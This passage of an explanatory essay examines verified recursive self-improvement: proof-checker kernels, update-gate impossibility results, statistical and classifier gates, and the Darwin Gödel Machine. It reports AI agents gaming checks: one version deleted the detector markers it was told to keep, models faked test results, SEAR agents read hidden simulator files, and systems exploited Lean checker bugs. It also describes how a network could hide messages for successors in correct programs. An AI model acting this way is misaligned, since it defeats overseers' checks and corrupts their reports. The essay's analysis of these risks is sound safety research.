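Löb's theorem was not an obstacle because the fidelity claim is not about truth. The claim is that the original program could have proved whatever the new one accepts. A could prove a similar statement about B from B's code. A got stuck only when it had to infer "*b* is safe" from "*T* proves that *b* is safe". Milawa never makes that inference within its logic. Davis designed the kernel to record a statement as a theorem whenever the current checker accepts it, without requiring a proof that this policy is sound.

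Milawa's users do want its theorems to be true, and their assurance comes from a proof done outside Milawa. Davis and Myreen used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the 1,700-line kernel follows it, and that the underlying Lisp system runs the kernel correctly, down to the machine code. HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, so this is like *T*₁₀₀ affirming *T*₉₉. The ten replacements use up no further levels, because the fidelity claim compares each new checker with the original. Davis's website, Kookamara, describes all the later checkers as accepting "only the same formulas" as the original.

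Milawa's arrangement has limits as a model for self-improvement. Its later checkers are faster, but they can't prove anything that the original couldn't have proved, given enough time and memory. A checker that rejected every proof would satisfy the fidelity claim but be useless. The claim also concerns the new checker's definition in logic, whereas the kernel runs a compiled program. Davis and Myreen had to make sure that the two always match, partly by preventing users from redefining the kernel's own functions, so that no one could prove one checker faithful and install another.

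### A robot that rewrites itself in higher-order logic

Milawa only checks proofs. Kumar, one of CakeML's developers, and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI wanted to find out how hard it would be to build an agent that acts on proofs. Working in HOL, the higher-order logic that HOL4 uses, let them build on CakeML.

Their agent lives in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. The task is to construct a robot that can turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same general design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a particular robot never gets destroyed. The robot's program has two parts. A suggester, which can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, proposes a command along with a proof that it is no worse than a default command. A simple verifier checks the proof, and the robot carries out the proposed command if the proof passes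 and the default if it doesn't.

By 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein had formally defined Botworld, designed the robot, and written part of a proof that the design works. The library for model polymorphism, which the robot would need in order to approve its successors, was unfinished.

Much of the difficulty was practical. The suggester's proofs are about Botworld, so the robot's internal version of the logic needs its own copies of the definitions of Botworld, the robot's goals, and the theories it trusts. The tool for copying these definitions slowed down disproportionately as their number grew. The team also had no verified way for a running program to execute new code, so they pasted the suggester's code into the robot's program. A later extension of CakeML that compiles code while a program runs may make this part easier.

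Kumar and Fallenstein concluded that the robot looked possible but would take more work than they had expected. They estimated four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools. That was before AI systems could write long formal proofs, so the work would probably take much less human labour today. Making proofs easier to write wouldn't remove the limit on what each theory can prove about itself, though, or supply a specification. Kumar and Fallenstein thought it was too early to prove things about AI systems in general, because nobody was clear enough about what the systems should do.

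### A fixed checker or the successor's own judgement

How much the obstacle matters for Chlipala's proposal depends on whether the checker is one of the parts that the system may replace.

Suppose people install a checker for *T* outside the self-improving system and don't let the system change it. Every version must submit each proposed action, including each rewrite, with a proof in *T* that the action is safe. If *T* is sound and its description of the world is accurate, every action the checker accepts is safe, however many times the system has rewritten itself. This follows by the same kind of induction that works for compilers. No version has to prove that *T* is sound, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. The part that generates proposals can change completely, like the suggester in Botworld.

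Suppose a rewrite produces a successor that acts on its own judgement and stops submitting proposals. The checker evaluates only that rewrite, so before accepting it, the checker needs a proof in *T* that everything the successor later decides to do will be safe. If the successor decides by looking for proofs in *T*, the checker has the same problem with it that A had with B. If the successor uses a stronger theory, *T* is even less likely to prove that theory sound. A weaker theory may pass, but if each successor needs a weaker theory than the last, the chain eventually runs out.

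As a compromise along Milawa's lines, the rule for accepting a successor could require a proof that the successor will act only on what *T* proves safe and will hold its own successors to the same rule. A can prove the first condition from B's code, without claiming that *T* is sound. Later versions could then contain their own, faster checkers. The system could never adopt a theory that proves more than *T*, but this may be a minor limitation for most engineering, since ordinary mathematics already covers a great deal.

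The compromise works only if people build the rule into the agent. An agent like the Gödel machine accepts a rewrite because it can prove that the rewrite serves its goals, but it can't in general prove within *T* that a successor faithful to *T* will serve them. If the agent is free to drop any rule it can't justify by its goals, it may drop the built-in rule.

A fixed checker also has practical drawbacks. It has to examine every action that matters, and many actions will be easier to take than to prove safe. A system that falls back on a default whenever it lacks a proof could lose to a competitor that acts without one, which would give its owners a reason to let it use its own judgement. Some safe changes will also have no proof. And a checker that nobody may replace keeps its bugs, which can be as serious as the ones in Lean's kernel. Somebody outside the system would therefore need the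 power to change the checker, and that person's changes would need checking too.

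## Procedures that accept or reject each self-modification

An update gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects each self-modification a system proposes. A fixed proof checker can serve as one. Several current AI agents use a simpler gate that runs each modified version on test tasks and keeps it if it scores well enough, as *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes. A gate is sound if it never accepts a modification it should reject, and complete if it never rejects one it should accept. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

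### A candidate that is good only if rejected

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic gate can have both properties if it has to judge every possible program. Let *p* be the current system and *q* a candidate to replace it. Each program has a true score *J*, which may be impossible to compute. The gate *V* must always finish, and it answers 1 to accept *q* or 0 to reject it. For all *p* and *q*:

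$$\text{Sound:}\quad V(p,q)=1\ \Rightarrow\ J(q)>J(p)$$

$$\text{Complete:}\quad J(q)>J(p)\ \Rightarrow\ V(p,q)=1$$

The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so that *J*(*p*) = 0. Now suppose somebody builds a candidate *q* that contains a copy of the gate and does the following:

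1. It runs *V*(*p*, *q*) to find out whether the gate accepts *q* itself.
2. If the gate accepts, *q* outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, *q* outputs 1.

The gate always finishes, so *q* does too. If the gate accepts *q*, *q* scores 0, which is no better than *p*, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects *q*, *q* scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

The first step requires *q* to refer to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in logic, guarantees that such programs exist, even though the definition looks circular. Programs that print their own source code are a familiar example. Moser and colleagues also proved their main theorems in Lean.

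For a single gate, this result is close to Rice's theorem, from 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. "Scores higher than *p*" is such a property. Moser and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate by predicting its decision, which is a formal version of gaming an evaluator.

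They also show that an easier task is impossible. Suppose the gate only has to pick one improvement from a list whenever the list contains one, rather than accept or reject every candidate correctly. It may also read the code of the program that generates the list. That program can still put a candidate like *q* first and fill the rest of the list with copies of *p*.

Making the gate random doesn't help. If a gate flipped coins but was wrong at most a third of the time on every candidate, simulating all the possible coin flips and taking the majority answer would give a sound and complete deterministic gate. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to build *q* deliberately, but *q* still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, although people also make mistakes.

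### What time limits and proofs restore

The argument requires programs with no limit on their running time. Suppose instead that the gate counts only answers that arrive within *T* steps, and considers a limited number of proposals, each of which the generator must produce in limited time. Moser and colleagues prove that the gate can then run every candidate and pick one that scores higher than *p*, if there is one. A candidate can no longer win by running the gate inside itself, because the gate takes more than *T* steps and the candidate runs out of time. However, the guarantee covers only the time-limited score.

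A gate can also require a proof that *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), as the Gödel machine does for its own utility function. If the proof system is sound, so is the gate, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer could list every pair (*p*, *q*) that such a gate would ever accept by trying all possible proofs, but no computer can list all the real improvements. This is because *q* can improve on *p* only if *p* scores 0, *p* may score 0 by running forever, and no procedure can list all the programs that run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to its list would make the list complete, which is impossible.

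In this example, the limitation affects the gate only when nobody can prove that the current version, *p*, fails. If people know that *p* outputs 0, then for any real improvement *q*, a record of *q* running and outputting 1 proves that it is better.

With safety rules, the difficulty lies in the candidate instead. No procedure can list all the programs that never take some forbidden action, so some safe candidates can't be proved safe. But engineers can often replace an unprovable program with a provable one that does the same thing. Suppose *q* never sends a forbidden message, but nobody can prove it. An engineer can add a filter that blocks any forbidden message from *q*. The filtered program is easy to prove safe, and if *q* is safe, the filter never blocks anything, so both programs send the same messages. This works only if the filter can recognise forbidden messages. It could stop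 a garage-door opener from obeying an unsigned command, but it couldn't recognise an ordinary-looking email that would contribute to a disaster a year later.

### A rising score and a worsening system

A gate that is sound and complete for the time-limited score can still accept updates that make a system worse. Moser and colleagues construct an example that works with any even number of tasks. With six tasks, the first version solves them all but slightly exceeds the time limit on each. Each update makes the system faster on one task but unable to solve another.

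| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After one update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After two updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because the measured score rises each time, even as the system loses half of its abilities. Nobody has tried to fool the gate, and none of the programs refers to it.

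Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would show that the first version solved six tasks and the last only three. They leave open how fast a system could drift if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these longer evaluations.

Proofs would prevent this particular drift. In *formal verification the ultimate fitness function*, Chlipala recommends using them to guide an evolutionary search. A gate could require a proof that the successor still solves, however slowly, every task its predecessor solved. This gate would reject the first update, but it would also reject a successor that solved a thousand new tasks and lost one unimportant old one, so people would have to decide which losses to allow.

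If the specification leaves out a requirement, as IronFleet's did with repeated requests, a system can stop meeting that requirement even though every modification has a valid proof. Running the proof again with a longer time limit would not reveal the problem.

### Why a classifier has to become stricter

Many of these procedures use a classifier, often trained on labelled examples, to estimate from some features of a proposed change whether it is safe. They neither run every candidate to completion nor require a proof. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a classifier can keep a system safe if the system never stops modifying itself.

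Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change in round *n*, and let *t*ₙ be the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens wants the total risk to stay finite while the expected number of accepted safe changes grows without limit:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n<\infty\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}t_n=\infty$$

The first condition means that the risk per round has to shrink. A classifier can reduce its risk only by becoming stricter, and if safe and unsafe changes look partly alike, a stricter classifier also rejects more safe changes. Scrivens uses a standard inequality to show how closely the two are linked:

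$$t_n\le C\,\delta_n^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<1$$

Here *C* and β depend on how much the safe and unsafe changes overlap. Suppose β is 2/3 and the permitted risk falls as 1/*n*². Then *t*ₙ falls at least as fast as 1/*n*^(4/3), so those chances have a finite sum and the gate accepts only finitely many safe changes, however long the system runs. Under mild conditions on the overlap, the same happens whenever the risk falls at least as fast as 1/*n*^*p* for some *p* greater than 1.

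Scrivens also calculates the most a classifier could achieve in a limited number of rounds. Suppose the features of each change boil down to one number that follows a bell curve, and safe changes average one standard deviation higher than unsafe ones. Over *N* rounds with a total risk budget *B*, the best possible classifier accepts, on average,

$$N\cdot\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+1\big)$$

safe changes, if a safe change is on offer in every round. Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For a million rounds and a budget of 1, the classifier may accept only one unsafe change in a million. It must set its threshold about 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change, which is 3.75 above the average safe one. Only about 87 safe changes in a million get over it. A sound verifier that accepted half of the safe changes would accept 500,000 and never accept an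 unsafe one.

These totals count accepted changes and don't measure how much the system improves. The 500,000 also depends on the changes being very small. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on a simulated robot controlled by a neural network with 240 parameters. All 18 failed to meet the two conditions, including one that had classified its training examples perfectly. The verifier accepted about half of the changes only when they were about a thirtieth as large as those given to the classifiers. For changes as large as the classifiers were given, its acceptance rate was below one in a million.

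### When the limit on classifiers doesn't apply

Scrivens lists several exceptions. A classifier can succeed if safe and unsafe changes don't overlap, for example because engineers allow only changes from a region they have already verified. The theorem may not apply if the parameters can take only discrete values. Over a short run, a classifier may accept enough changes to be useful. Some risk schedules, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), have a finite total but fall so slowly that a classifier might keep accepting changes forever, though at a very low rate.

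Scrivens also treats the limit as applying to any yes-or-no rule, but the verifier is itself a yes-or-no rule. It accepts any version close enough to one already known to be safe. The theorem assumes that unsafe changes exist wherever safe ones do, so it doesn't apply to the verifier, because all changes close to a verified version are safe. The important difference is therefore whether somebody has proved something about the changes that the gate accepts.

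Collecting more evidence is another solution, at least for ordinary improvements. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that compares each candidate with the current version on fresh test cases. The gate divides the total allowed chance of error among its attempts, for example by allowing attempt *k* a chance of 0.05/(*k*(*k*+1)). These chances add up to 5%, so the gate has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement.

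If the number of test cases is capped, this gate also gradually stops accepting changes. In one calculation with a cap of 512, its chance of confirming a certain small improvement was 24% on the first attempt, 5% on the tenth and 1% on the fortieth. Wu and colleagues prove that a gate with a fixed limit on the strength of its evidence per attempt accepts only finitely many changes. But the number of cases it needs grows slowly. If each comparison gives a result between −1 and 1 and the candidate's true average advantage is μ, the gate accepts it with probability at least 1 − ε when the number of cases exceeds

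$$\frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}\right)^2$$

where α*ₖ* is the error chance allowed for attempt *k*. For an advantage of 0.1 and an even chance of acceptance, this comes to about 1,500 cases on the first attempt and about 8,100 on the millionth. A gate that can afford somewhat longer tests as time goes on can therefore keep both its total risk bounded and its standards workable, as long as the improvements themselves don't become too small to detect.

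That makes statistical gates more promising than they appear from Scrivens's figures, but only for average performance. Wu and colleagues point out that their certificate does not limit catastrophic losses in rare cases. If a change made a system slightly better in nearly every case and disastrous in one case in a billion, a test with 8,100 cases would almost certainly miss the disaster. The certificate's guarantee also holds only if the system can't change the tests, the error budget or the gate.

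### What the verified region certifies

Scrivens's verifier is easiest to understand in the robot experiment. The robot has to move between points without hitting any of three obstacles. First, a full simulation establishes that the current controller never brings the robot closer than a distance *m* to an obstacle on a list of 100 journeys. Next comes a number *L* that limits how far the robot's path can shift when its parameters change. If θ₀ is the list of the current parameters and θ a proposed new list, the gate accepts when

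$$\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert<\frac{m}{L}$$

Under this condition the path shifts by less than *m*, so the robot can't reach an obstacle. The check takes about 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for the simulation.

The proof is valid if *L* is large enough, but it covers only the 100 listed journeys, with every obstacle in its original position. Scrivens gives proved values of *L* for networks of up to 17,408 parameters. The safe region for the largest of these has a radius of about 0.00003. For larger models, Scrivens estimates *L* from samples and adds a safety factor, so the guarantee holds only if the resulting value is high enough.

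Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, by fine-tuning 147,456 added parameters and sampling versions around the result. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed below twice that of the fine-tuned model. All 50 sampled versions inside the region were safe, and the gate accepted about 35% of safe changes. Only 8 of the 100 versions outside the region were unsafe. The test shows that the method can run on a language model, but a model that fluently wrote instructions for a crime would also have counted as safe.

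### Room to improve inside a safe region

A fixed region soon leaves little room for further improvement. In the robot experiment, a search inside one region improved performance by about 3% and ended almost at the region's edge. The gate could keep accepting changes there forever, which would satisfy Scrivens's condition of unlimited acceptances, but those changes would only move the system around within the same small region.

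Scrivens therefore moves the region. When the system nears the edge, a full check verifies the best version found so far, and a new region starts from that version. Over ten regions, the robot's performance improved by about 10%. But in the run that Scrivens describes in detail, the safety margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 because faster routes passed closer to the obstacles.

Progress came even closer to stopping on a simulated robot arm with obstacles in its workspace. The safety margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001, the radius of the region shrank from 0.084 to 0.005, and the score stopped rising after the sixth region. If each region is smaller than the last by a constant factor, the total distance the system can travel is finite, even over infinitely many regions. In one of five runs, the gate accepted 6 unsafe versions in 400 checks. A sound gate never accepts an unsafe version, so the estimate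 of *L* was presumably too low.

Without obstacles, the arm's margin grew as the arm improved. But "safe" in that experiment meant that the arm's average score stayed above a threshold, so a better score always counted as safer.

The moving region also depends on the full check at each new starting point. Scrivens trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. The quick distance check approved 158 steps, and the other 42 passed a full check of ten adversarial prompts. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 full checks failed, and the final model did not count as safe. The distance check still approved nearly as many steps. It saves time between full checks, but it can't compensate for problems that a full check misses.

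This kind of region also cannot contain a successor with a different design, because the distance between two lists of parameters is defined only if both versions have the same set of parameters. If a system replaced its neural network with a larger one or rewrote its planning software, someone would have to write a new proof for the new design.

### Does the worst case cover systems built to be provable?

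Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from Rice's theorem in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Suppose a rule *U* turns any program into its successor, and at least one program with a given safety property has a successor without it. Under a few technical conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether *U* preserves its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem by treating "*U* preserves this program's status" as a property of what the program computes.

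Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, but a small example shows that this doesn't follow. Let *P* be the property of answering every question, and let the rule *U* depend on a program's answer to question 0. If that answer is even, the successor adds 2 to each of the program's answers. If it is odd, the successor never answers anything. *U* meets all the conditions of the theorem, because the successor of every program whose first answer is odd lacks *P*.

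A program that answers 0 to every question could have successors that answer 2, then 4, then 6, and so on. Each program behaves differently from the last, but a two-line induction proves that they all answer every question. The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every program, but not a proof that one particular chain of programs stays safe forever.

Ordinary verification works the same way. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes, but de Gouw and colleagues proved that the corrected TimSort always does. They could choose which program to write and what to prove about it. Chlipala has this kind of choice in mind in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* when he suggests that proofs could establish properties that remain true throughout an evolutionary process. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that the theorem may not apply if designers limit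 the system to a fixed set of permitted changes, though this would reduce its ability to improve.

Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems concerns verifiers that check a system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. For any such verifier, some system behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others, and its successors can keep doing this as the set grows. This is a serious limitation of testing, but the theorem doesn't cover proofs about the code itself, such as the one for insertion sort.

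The same paper argues that having one AI supervise another only postpones the problem, because an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and would also modify itself. A proof checker does not have to be that general or modify itself, as Milawa's small original checker shows.

For Chlipala's proposal, the worst-case theorems mainly rule out a gate that can judge whatever a self-improving system produces. People can still use a sound gate if the system designs successors that come with proofs and uses only those. The theorems don't show how much capability the system would lose under this restriction, which depends on whether people or AIs can prove the required properties of the most capable designs.

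## Self-improving AI built from neural networks

The most capable AI systems rely on large neural networks, and nobody has proved much about how those networks behave. AI companies already use these systems to help build their successors. The companies use tests and human judgement where Chlipala would want proofs.

### How much AI research AI already does

By June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a securities filing that October, Anthropic put the share for September at over 90%. The company also tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the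 company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based that estimate on ratings by its own models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October studying Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and says the true speedup could be from about 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate drops to 1.4 times if the calculation includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration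 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's own report in August was more cautious. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes it as saying that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but adds that the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

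A company changes its models, data and tools at the same time, which makes it hard to see what any one change did. A small system that edits its own code is easier to examine.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was impractical because it had to prove that a change to itself was an improvement before making it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so its system tests each change instead.

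The system is a programming agent. It consists of a language model and some Python code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The agent can rewrite the Python code, but the model stays fixed. The first version had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them whole. A typical round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
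2. A separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement.
4. The new version tries ten programming tasks and, if it does well enough, at least 50 more.
5. If the new version still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

As an update gate, this accepts almost anything that works. The score matters mainly in the choice of parents. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the rule. If a version has solved a share *s* of its tasks and already has *c* children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

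$$\frac{1}{1+c}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-0.5)}}$$

A version that solves half its tasks is therefore about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth, if both have the same number of children. The system can't edit this rule or the archive.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best version solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real faults in open-source Python projects, up from 20% for the first version. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had given itself finer editing tools and learned to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. These gains didn't depend on the particular model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the search, the first version scored 19% and the best one 59.5%.

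In the public logs, he found no evidence that the agent's edits responded to the failures that prompted them. An edit that responds to a failure should repair it more often than the parent's other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, and chance would have given about 16. On SWE-bench, a typical edit repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six.

He then simulated the process with edits that made the agent better or worse at random, with an average effect of zero. The simulated runs used the system's own rules for choosing parents and reached a typical best score of 51%, almost exactly what the real system achieved. This shows that selection alone could have produced the whole rise. It doesn't prove that the real edits were aimless, and in He's separate experiments with small models, showing a model a relevant failure sometimes did help. In a version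 without the archive, where each working agent replaced the last, the score never got above about 23%.

If improvement comes mostly from selection, any flaw in the judge affects the result. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen when they used the system on a different problem. After reading a very long history, the model inside the agent sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had all passed, when it hadn't run anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

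Version 114 got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The detector therefore had nothing to find, although the model could still invent test results. Version 96 scored 1.67 without cheating.

A proof would not have helped if people had used the detector's rule as the specification. That rule, "No marker appears in the model's text", was true of version 114, and a proof assistant could have confirmed it. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector from the agent, and they found that cheating was more common when they didn't hide it. But the agent could still edit the files containing the markers that the detector relied on.

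### Why it is hard to prove things about a network

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. In a simple kind, each layer takes the list of numbers *h* from the layer before, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, adds some constants *b*, and replaces any negative results with zero:

$$h_{k+1}=\max(0,\ W_k h_k+b_k)$$

Engineers could specify each part of the lightbulb controller separately, but nobody writes separate specifications for the layers of a neural network. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce errors in the final output, and it never sets a requirement for layer 12's output that a proof about layer 13 could assume.

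This is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because a program can generate the intermediate specifications, and nobody has to understand or trust them. Neural-network verifiers do roughly this. They start with a range of permitted inputs, calculate the range of values each number in the first layer can take, use those ranges to calculate the ranges in the second layer, and so on. The ranges act as contracts between layers, and the final theorem doesn't mention them.

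The ranges soon become too wide. Suppose a tiny network takes an input *x* between −1 and 1, calculates *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*), and outputs *a* + *b*. The output is never more than 1. But *a* and *b* can each be anywhere from 0 to 1, so a verifier that uses only their ranges calculates an upper bound of 2, because the ranges don't show that one of *a* and *b* is always 0. The verifier can get the correct bound by treating positive and negative *x* separately. However, each split can double the number of cases, so 50 splits could produce about 10^15 of them. Good verifiers avoid most of the splitting, but they still struggle with large networks and wide ranges of inputs.

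The properties that people verify are also narrow. A common one is robustness, which says that small changes to an image *x*₀ don't change the label the network gives it:

$$\forall x:\ \lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ \text{label}(x)=\text{label}(x_0)$$

In other words, if no pixel value changes by more than ε, the label stays the same. A network that labelled every image "cat" would satisfy this property. Other properties are rules for controllers. A standard test case is a set of networks, each with about 13,000 parameters, for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Under one rule, the network must not advise the pilot that all is clear if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed.

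Verifiers can handle much larger networks if they only have to check a small enough range of inputs. In 2022 the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, added a test with an image classifier of about 138 million parameters, but some of the test's problems allowed only one pixel to change. Scrivens proved bounds only for networks of up to 17,408 parameters. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

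Even a perfect verifier would need a formal property to check. Nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train a vision network on labelled photographs, which don't determine the right answer for any other photograph. For a self-driving car, engineers could instead specify how the car must behave, for example that it must keep a minimum distance from every object, and then work out what the vision network has to detect. This approach is close to Chlipala's proposal, although the proof would also need a description of the streets and of how the camera records them. It is much harder for a network that gives advice or plans research, because those tasks have no equivalent of the distance between a car and a pedestrian.

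### Building AI from parts designed to be proved

Chlipala would prefer to build AI from parts designed to be proved correct. The Darwin Gödel Machine already contains some good candidates. One of the most useful tools it produced replaces a piece of text in a file, but only if that text occurs exactly once. Its specification is short. If the file consists of *u*, then the old text, then *v*, and the old text occurs nowhere else, the result must be *u*, then the new text, then *v*. Otherwise the file must stay unchanged. Every later version of the tool could come with a proof that it meets the same specification, however much its code changed.

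Such a proof would stop the agent from damaging files by accident. But the tool raised the agent's score by helping the model work better, which no proof about the tool can establish.

Experiments with robots suggest that ordinary programs can handle more of a robot's task than one might expect. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models improved a robot's performance through practice. In one approach, the model wrote a Python program to control the robot. In another, it trained a neural network on successful runs of such programs. On the hardest set of simulated tasks, the programs succeeded 68% of the time and the networks 47%. People can read parts of such a program, and in principle they could specify some of those parts and prove that they meet their specifications. But the program still has to call a neural network to find objects in the camera image.

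The programs also failed badly when one of their assumptions was false. They assumed that the camera hadn't moved when they converted positions in the image into positions in the room. When the researchers moved it, the programs' success rate fell to 9%, while the trained networks kept 69%. A proof based on the same assumption would not have helped, though writing the assumption down might have prompted an engineer to add a check on the camera's position.

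Nobody knows how to build a system from provable parts that matches a large network at language and vision in general. AI may make it easier to try, since agents can now write programs like lean-zip along with their proofs. But to replace the network itself, someone would have to specify what it does, and nobody can do that for most of its uses.

### Letting the network propose and a checker decide

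The alternative is to keep the network but not trust it. The network produces an artefact *a*, such as a program or a circuit design, together with a proof π that *a* meets the specification ψ. A small fixed checker examines the proof, and the artefact goes into use only if the checker accepts it. If the checker is sound,

$$\text{Check}(a,\pi)=1\ \Rightarrow\ a\text{ satisfies }\psi$$

The network doesn't appear in this formula, so the guarantee holds even if the network is badly trained or hostile, or if its makers replace it every week. The same is true of CryptOpt's random search and the suggester in Botworld.

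The guarantee covers only the artefact, not what the network does while searching for it. In the SEAR experiments, a sealed judge graded the finished programs on test scenes that the agents weren't supposed to see. Some agents got around the seal, for example by reading object shapes from the simulator's files. A proof about the finished program would not stop an agent from doing this, or something worse with its network connection. The network therefore also needs a secure container, which could itself be formally verified.

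A hostile network could also hide information in its choice among correct artefacts, as Chlipala's email server could in the order of its messages. If a program contains 30 separate pairs of neighbouring instructions whose order makes no difference, their order can encode any six-letter word, so one version of the network could leave a message for the next in a correct program. The checker could prevent this by putting every accepted program into a standard form before anyone uses it, though this might undo some of the optimisation.

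The network may also look for a bug in the checker, as AI systems have already done with Lean. If it can't meet the specification, exploiting a bug may be the easiest way to get its output accepted.

This design works best when people want something they can specify, such as faster cryptographic code or a database that never loses a record. If the artefact is a new neural network, the checker can establish only properties that neural network verifiers can handle. Much of what people want from AI has no formal specification. For example, a doctor who asks for a diagnosis wants the network's own judgement, which a proof checker can't check without a specification.

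A company could still have its AI propose compilers, containers and processors, each with a proof, but the company would have to evaluate the new network that ran on them in some other way.

### What happens to safeguards after many updates

Two recent experiments followed such evaluations over repeated updates. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, had a language model revise its answers to 189 questions up to 20 times and measured how far each answer moved from the first one. Their index combines four kinds of change, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

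$$0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}}+0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}+0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}}+0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

The distribution term compares the model's recent answers, as a group, with its original ones. The revision was supposed to stop if the index passed 0.44, a threshold the team set using a small trial. On average, the index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. Scores rose by 18.3% on programming questions and 16.8% on mathematics, but by only 3.8% on questions that tested truthfulness.

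Every answer also had to follow explicit rules. The programming and mathematics answers never broke theirs, which included using valid syntax and avoiding banned libraries. The truthfulness answers broke theirs 170 times, and in 91 of those cases the model had made something up. The only rules broken were those that need judgement, which a program can't check precisely. The average drift index stayed below its threshold throughout, so it was a poor guide to whether an answer was true. The index measures how different an answer is, and a false answer can be very similar to a true one.

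The experiment is weak evidence about self-improving systems, because only the prompts and answers changed, not the model's weights. Sahoo and colleagues also didn't run the process without the safeguards, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards helped. The paper also gives two different figures for the share of questions on which the answers settled, 27.5% and 91.5%.

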